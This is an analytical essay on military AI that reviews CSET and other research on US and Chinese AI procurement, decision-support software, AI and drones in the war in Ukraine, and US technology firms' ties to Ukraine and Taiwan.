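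*U.S. and Chinese Military AI Purchases* (2023) compares contracts from both countries for April to November 2020. It counts 300 American contracts and 119 Chinese ones, whereas CSET's first study counted 343 Chinese contracts. Both studies cover the same months, so the drop is not evidence of a change in Chinese buying. The most likely explanation is a narrower definition of a military AI contract. The first study accepted most things that the Chinese notices called "intelligent", and it included purchases by state-owned companies and research institutes as well as by the armed services. Leaving out those other buyers would still leave roughly 190 contracts, because the services had awarded 3,726 of the public contracts and about one in 20 of these concerned AI. The researchers therefore probably applied a stricter test for AI as well.

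The 2023 study found that the two militaries were giving similar uses of AI a similar amount of attention, above all autonomous vehicles and surveillance. Neither seemed to be buying much AI for command and control, though CSET warned that its data and method might explain this result. Small suppliers were common in both countries. The 300 American contracts went to 249 vendors, only eight of which won three or more, and the 119 Chinese contracts went to 102 vendors. Universities won 14 percent of the Chinese contracts and 3 percent of the American ones.

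CSET cautioned that the pandemic was disrupting supply chains and business in those months, so they may not represent normal purchasing. It also noted that the two countries' military bureaucracies, defense industries and procurement systems are very different, and that many contracts did not fit any of the seven categories used for the comparison. *Harnessed Lightning* had drawn those categories from the Chinese contracts, so sorting American purchases into them could make the two militaries look more alike than they are. The comparison supports the finding that both were buying autonomous vehicles and surveillance tools, but it doesn't show that they were spending similar amounts or getting equally good equipment.

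### Chinese suppliers and requests since 2023

In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) examined a much larger and more recent sample of 2,857 notices of AI-related contract awards that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. "Military-civil fusion" is the Chinese government's policy of getting civilian companies and universities to contribute to military modernization. They used keywords and large language models to find the notices and extract the details, and checked some of the results by hand. Their definition of AI-related contracts was broad and included virtual reality platforms and smart manufacturing.

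Of the 3,789 organizations that bid, 1,560 won at least one contract. McFaul and colleagues examined the 338 that won at least two. Nearly three-quarters of these were "nontraditional vendors", defined as companies that report no state ownership, and two-thirds of those vendors were founded after 2010. Still, 11 of the 15 most successful bidders were state-owned companies or research institutions with ties to the defense sector. The most successful of the companies were the electronics group CETC, the space group CASC and the weapons maker NORINCO.

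The three-quarters figure overstates the importance of the nontraditional vendors. The researchers credited subsidiaries' contracts to their parent companies. This avoids underrating the big groups, but it also counts many state-owned firms as a single entry. Counting contracts instead of organizations avoids this problem. The nontraditional vendors won 764 contracts, more than either state-owned companies or research institutions. Based on the study's other figures, all 338 organizations won about 1,600, so the vendors' share was a little under half. McFaul and colleagues acknowledge that some of these vendors will also have ties to the state that they don't report.

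The contracts were still small. The 2,090 contracts with a published value totaled $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000, close to the 2020 figure. The number of notices rose from 1,039 in May to December 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024. McFaul and colleagues call this a 16 percent increase, but their counts give 20 percent. They base their statement that the PLA "significantly expanded" its AI procurement on this comparison alone, because the data for early 2023 are incomplete. Some of the rise could come from the PLA publishing more of its awards. They say it is unclear whether military-civil fusion brought in the new suppliers.

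Most of the nontraditional vendors and research institutions are not under US sanctions, so the PLA could still buy from them even if the United States sanctioned the old defense groups. But many of these firms also sell to civilians, so broad restrictions could cut off harmless trade and research. McFaul and colleagues recommend deciding whether to restrict each organization based on evidence about it.

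Requests for proposals describe what a product is supposed to do in more detail than award notices, which are better at showing who sold it. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines thousands of these requests from the same two years, concentrating on command, communications, cyber operations, surveillance and targeting. The requests ranged from drone swarms and deepfake tools to systems for making decisions, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. Budgets were often small and suppliers had only three to six months to deliver, which fits quick experiments better than equipment for the whole PLA.

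The requests also complicate the 2023 finding that neither military was buying much AI for command and control. The PLA may have become more interested in it after 2020, or requests may describe such software more clearly than contract names do. CSET recommends that the United States invest in ways to deceive and withstand Chinese surveillance systems, and talk to China to reduce the risk of miscalculation by promoting responsible use of decision support systems. Preparing early is reasonable because countermeasures take time to develop, but the requests can't show which of the Chinese systems will work.

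### Decision support in the US military

The best-known American program in this field is Project Maven, on which the Pentagon worked with leading technology companies. Military leaders have credited it with greatly reducing the time needed to find and strike targets, according to the Brennan Center's *Business of Military AI*. Probasco's *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), a study of how the Army's 18th Airborne Corps adopted the software, reported that about 20 people using it could match the targeting work of a cell of more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The corps achieved this through repeated exercises in which soldiers tried the software and developers revised it. However, the comparison is between exercises and a real war, and it measures how efficiently the staff worked, not whether they chose the right targets.

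Targeting is only one use for such software, hence the title of Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco's July 2026 report, *Beyond Targeting*. In 2020, Konaev and colleagues described some of the obstacles to wider use. A commander who can't see why a system recommends an action may be reluctant to follow it. Their strategic assessment also cites research by RAND, a think tank, which found that DOD often lacked the data it needed for AI. Where data existed, people often could not access them, understand them, trace their origin or combine them with data from other systems. A successful trial in one unit was also hard to repeat elsewhere, because older computer systems needed rebuilding and staff needed training.

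New software can also create work. Research on Army convoys that mix crewed and driverless trucks found that fewer people would be at risk, but the remaining soldiers would have more sensing and decision-making to do. A headquarters could have the same problem if it cuts its staff and leaves the remaining staff to check many more recommendations.

Speed can also escalate a crisis. In a RAND wargame, the players for the United States and Japan set their air defenses to fully autonomous to show China their resolve. When North Korea unexpectedly fired a missile over Japan, the system intercepted it and then fired back at North Korea. The game shows how a setting chosen to deter one country can start a fight with another, though not how likely that is. Konaev and colleagues recommended teaching units how their systems can fail and running more wargames about AI that was close to deployment.

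## AI in the war in Ukraine

Konaev's first comments on Russia's full-scale invasion were about fighting in cities, which she had studied before she worked on AI. On February 27, 2022, three days into the war, *India Today* quoted her as saying that "Russia's way of fighting in cities is about devastation, displacement, and depopulation", according to the Atlantic Council's *Konaev in India Today on Russian urban warfare campaigns* (2022). A month later, in a column excerpted by CNAS (2022), she explained to Bloomberg why such attacks are also hard on the attacker. She gave the example of the Iraqi city of Mosul, where driving out the Islamic State took nine months even with American help, killed thousands of people and left little standing.

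Konaev developed the argument in *Russia's Urban Warfare Predictably Struggles* (*Foreign Policy*, April 4, 2022). Russia had spent billions on its armed forces since 2008, and after its large exercises and air campaign in Syria, many people expected it to overwhelm Ukraine quickly. Konaev agreed that Russian troops had turned out to be poorly trained and badly led. But she argued that any army would have struggled in Mariupol, Kharkiv and Kyiv, and that Americans who blamed only Russian incompetence could overestimate their own forces in the same way.

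In *Can Ukraine's Military Keep Winning?*, published in *Foreign Affairs* on May 9, 2022, Konaev and Beliakova described Russian commanders sending tanks down open roads without infantry to look for ambushes, and leaving their supply lines largely undefended. Small Ukrainian units with portable antitank weapons exploited both mistakes, often before the Russians reached a city.

Konaev and Beliakova mostly credit Ukraine's success to reform, training, morale and a command structure that let regional commanders run their own operations. The Ukrainian army had around 6,000 combat-ready soldiers in 2014 and almost 150,000 by January 2022. The United States had given $6.1 billion in security assistance since 2014, more than half of it after the invasion began. They don't mention AI, and the closest they come is a Telegram chatbot that civilians used to report Russian movements.

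They warned that these ambush tactics would work less well in the open country of the Donbas, in eastern Ukraine, where the army would need more tanks, artillery and troops. The Atlantic Council's *Konaev in Foreign Affairs on Ukraine's military tactics* (2022) summarizes the article as a call for guerrilla tactics in the Donbas, nearly the opposite of its argument. Their forecast of a brutal fight there that would not be swift and might not be decisive has held up well.

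### Which army was learning faster

By early 2023 the front had barely moved for months. In *Agile Ukraine, Lumbering Russia*, published in *Foreign Affairs* on March 28, 2023, Konaev and her CSET colleague Owen Daniels argued that Ukraine had adapted quickly to new conditions and Russia had not. Vandenbroeck's *The Promise Of Military Adaptation* reproduces the article, including its evidence, with slight rewording.

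Ukrainian crews soon mastered HIMARS, an American mobile rocket launcher, and built wooden decoys to protect it. Artillery units worked with drone teams that found targets and helped aim unguided shells. Soldiers rigged small Chinese-made Mavic drones to drop grenades. None of this required much AI. The clearest example of AI was software from the American company Primer that recorded, transcribed, translated and analyzed Russian messages sent over insecure channels, but the evidence that Ukrainian forces were using it came from Primer itself.

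Konaev and Daniels contrasted Russia's performance with its earlier experiments in Syria. The Russian government said its forces had tested 600 weapons and other pieces of equipment there. Some had failed, including the Uran-9, an armed ground robot that had trouble with communications, navigation and moving targets. Konaev and Daniels saw hardly any such experimentation in Ukraine. There were reports of the KUB-BLA, a loitering munition (a drone that circles until it finds something to attack) designed to identify targets with AI, but there was little evidence of its use, and some observers doubted the reports.

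Konaev and Daniels used different kinds of evidence for Ukraine and Russia. Ukraine and its suppliers publicized their successes, and the researchers acknowledged that Kyiv had an incentive to do so because it wanted more Western weapons. They also said it was hard to tell whether Ukraine was using a new technology widely or had tried it only a few times. For Russia, they relied heavily on what analysts had not seen, but an army can learn a good deal without showing it in public.

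Konaev and Daniels did not expect technology to decide the war. They warned that Ukraine was still facing "a far larger army" whose leaders were willing to accept enormous losses.

Less than six months later they published a very different assessment of Russia. *The Russians Are Getting Better*, in *Foreign Affairs* (2023), appeared on September 6, during Ukraine's slow summer counteroffensive. Russia's learning had been "slow, painful, expensive, and cumbersome", they wrote in a passage quoted by the Atlantic Council, but it was producing results. Bailey, Stepanenko and colleagues (2023), in *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, September 8, 2023*, a daily report from the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), set out much of their evidence:

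| Area | What Russia had changed | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Command posts | Headquarters out of range of most Ukrainian weapons, forward posts deeper underground | Units still struggled to share information with each other in real time |
| Communications | Field cables and safer radios between command posts and the front | Signals from battalion level down often unencrypted |
| Artillery | Closer links with reconnaissance, for greater accuracy | Growing limits on massed fire |
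| Electronic warfare | One major jamming system every 10 kilometers, instead of about 10 every 20 kilometers | Limited coverage and interference with Russia's own equipment |

According to the jamming figures, Russia had a fifth as many major jamming systems per kilometer as before. Bailey and colleagues inferred that each system now covered more ground. But Russia may also have spread the systems out so that a single Ukrainian strike would destroy fewer, and filled the gaps with smaller equipment. The same ISW report cites research by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London think tank, which found that Russian troops were scattering cheaper Pole-21 jammers and treating them as disposable.

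All the changes in the table are possible without AI. Konaev and Daniels attributed Ukraine's difficulties only partly to Russian learning. Russia Matters' *Russia Analytical Report, Sept. 5-11, 2023* (2023) quotes them as saying that Ukraine's slow pace was also partly due to the difficulty of attacking an entrenched enemy and delays in getting the right weapons.

Konaev wrote about AI in the war more directly in a September 2023 report for CNA, an American defense research organization. CSET also lists her comments to *TIME* on large technology companies in the war and to the Associated Press on drone swarms in US and Chinese military planning.

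Later research supports the September article better than the March one, whose description of a Russian army with little interest in new tactics or technology was out of date within months. Michael Kofman, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2024), found that Russian forces had adapted "relatively quickly" in their use of drones and electronic warfare. By late 2023 they were getting better at finding and striking targets as they appeared. Ryan argues in *Russia's Adaptation Advantage* that Russia came to lead in strategic adaptation. The Egmont Institute's *Beyond Lessons Learned* describes the Russian system for learning from combat as Russia's most important military innovation since 2022, ahead of any weapon.

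The March article's warning about the limits of adaptation has held up better, and it also applied to Russia. Kofman found that Russian small units coordinated better but larger formations still could not maneuver. ISW's *The Russian Military Forecasting the Threat* reached a similar conclusion about 2025, and RUSI's *Russia's Selective Adaptation* (2026) contrasts Russia's tactical flexibility with its rigidity at higher levels. Russian advances largely stalled in 2026 as Ukraine learned to counter Russia's infiltration tactics, according to the Kyiv Independent.

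In *Innovation and Adaptation*, Bolton and Nagl (2026) give technology more credit than Konaev and Daniels did in 2023. They rank the effects and promise of emerging technology among the most important lessons of the war's third year, alongside an older idea, mission command, in which senior officers set the goal and let subordinates decide how to reach it. Mission command is close to the flexible command that Konaev and Beliakova praised in 2022.

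### Drones that finish the attack themselves

The Kyiv Independent reports that small explosive drones now cause around 80 percent of battlefield casualties. That figure includes casualties from drones that a pilot steers all the way to the target, so it doesn't measure how many of the drones use AI.

Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, has studied software that takes over steering an attack drone at the end of its flight. A pilot normally steers a small attack drone by watching video from its camera. The radio link often fails close to the target, where jamming is strong and the drone flies so low that hills and buildings block the signal. With last-stage guidance, the pilot marks the target on the screen while the link still works. The software then finds the same object in each new video frame and steers toward it, so the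 drone can finish the attack after losing contact.

In 2025 Bondar reported that this kind of guidance raised the success rate from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. That would reduce the average number of drones needed for each successful strike from between five and ten to fewer than one and a half. An improvement that large would save money and pilots' time and make jamming much less useful as a defense.

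The software probably helps, because it addresses a real problem for pilots, but the size of the improvement is uncertain. A fair comparison would use equally skilled pilots against similar targets under the same jamming, and would count every drone launched. If a unit saves its guided drones for clear weather and exposed vehicles, or counts only flights in which the software locked on, the success rate will overstate the software's effect. Developers also have an interest in reporting high figures. Both armies also fly drones controlled through a thin optical fiber, an alternative that jammers can't affect and that needs no AI.

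With last-stage guidance, a person still chooses the target. In more recent work, Bondar makes the stronger claim that Russia has probably fielded a fully autonomous system, one that can find and attack a target without a person selecting it. This is hard to confirm. Investigators who recover a drone can identify its camera and processor, and perhaps find software for choosing targets, but they would need mission records or a reliable witness to know whether its crew let that software choose during an attack. Even a confirmed case would not show how many such drones Russia has or how often they hit the wrong target.

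The March 2023 article also judged that Russia seemed unwilling or unable to field its autonomous systems in Ukraine. If Bondar is right, that judgment is now out of date too. Konaev and Daniels had good reason at the time to doubt the reports about the KUB-BLA, but their doubts about one munition in 2023 are not evidence about what Russia can do in 2026.

### Smaller programs for Russian commanders

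According to CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*, Russia no longer gives priority to building a single automated system for its whole command. It is gradually moving toward software that troops need for particular jobs, such as managing drones, and is adding AI to some of it.

Russia's shift from one large system to separate programs began to show in 2023, when RUSI noted that Russian forces were making wider use of command apps that required less training. Separate programs are quicker to write and easier to replace when they fail. But they may do little about the difficulty of sharing information between units, which Konaev and Daniels identified as a weakness that September. Two brigades with good software may still be unable to see each other's targets, especially when they belong to different branches of the forces and a commander has put them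 side by side at short notice, as happened in western Zaporizhia. One large system was supposed to solve that problem, and the shift suggests that Russia found the task too slow or too difficult during a war.

Bondar also found that Russia uses open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. This matters for a country under sanctions because a foreign company can refuse to sell Russia an online service or cut off its account, but it can't take back a model that Russian engineers have already downloaded. Running the model still takes chips, which Russia has to import, and a general-purpose model that summarizes reports well may be of little use for guiding a drone. The fact that Russian developers use such models therefore doesn't show that the models have improved Russia's results in battle.

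### American companies in Ukraine and Taiwan

Ukraine has depended heavily on services that foreign companies can withdraw. Soon after the invasion, its government appealed to Elon Musk on Twitter and obtained Starlink, the satellite internet service run by his company SpaceX. Starlink kept military communications working. Konaev and Daniels also named Microsoft, Palantir and the satellite companies Planet, Capella Space and Maxar among the firms that supplied data, equipment or other help, directly or through Western intermediaries.

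In *Which Ties Will Bind?* (2024), CSET examined 18 American technology companies that had supported Ukraine and asked whether Taiwan could expect similar help in a conflict with China. Eight of the 18 had extensive economic links to China. A company that sells or manufactures a great deal there could lose much of its business if it helped Taiwan, so it might hesitate or refuse.

The war in Ukraine doesn't test this argument directly. Russia was a small market for most American technology companies, so they gave up little by taking Ukraine's side. In addition, all 18 companies CSET studied had helped Ukraine. To find out whether firms with more to lose were more likely to stay out, CSET would have needed to compare them with similar companies that did nothing.

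Some evidence from other industries suggests that many companies put up with political pressure to protect their existing business in Russia. About 1,000 companies from countries allied with Ukraine had combined revenues of about $172 billion in Russia in 2022, according to Kyiv School of Economics figures quoted by Russia Matters. By September 2023, roughly half had said they would stay or had not decided. However, a company could keep selling in Russia and still help Ukraine.

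Starlink fits the argument about economic exposure less well. Musk said in September 2023 that SpaceX had refused an emergency request to extend coverage to Sevastopol, in Russian-occupied Crimea, for an attack on the Russian fleet. He said that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. SpaceX had no large Russian business to protect, so a measure of economic exposure would not have predicted the refusal. Musk's views and fear of escalation mattered more. His other interests could also matter in a Taiwan crisis, since he runs Tesla, which has a large factory in Shanghai.

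CSET's 2025 follow-up examined 17 companies' links to Taiwan. A company with staff, data centers or essential suppliers on the island has its own reasons to want Taiwan to survive. But a Chinese blockade or attack would also threaten those assets, and the company might try to protect them by staying neutral.

If the United States joined the fighting or imposed severe sanctions, American firms could lose their Chinese business whatever they did, and would have less reason to hold back from helping Taiwan. Their exposure to China is likely to influence them more early in a crisis or during a blockade, while they still hope to keep their customers there. Taiwan could reduce the risk of losing their help by signing contracts in advance and arranging alternatives for services that only one company provides, above all satellite communications.
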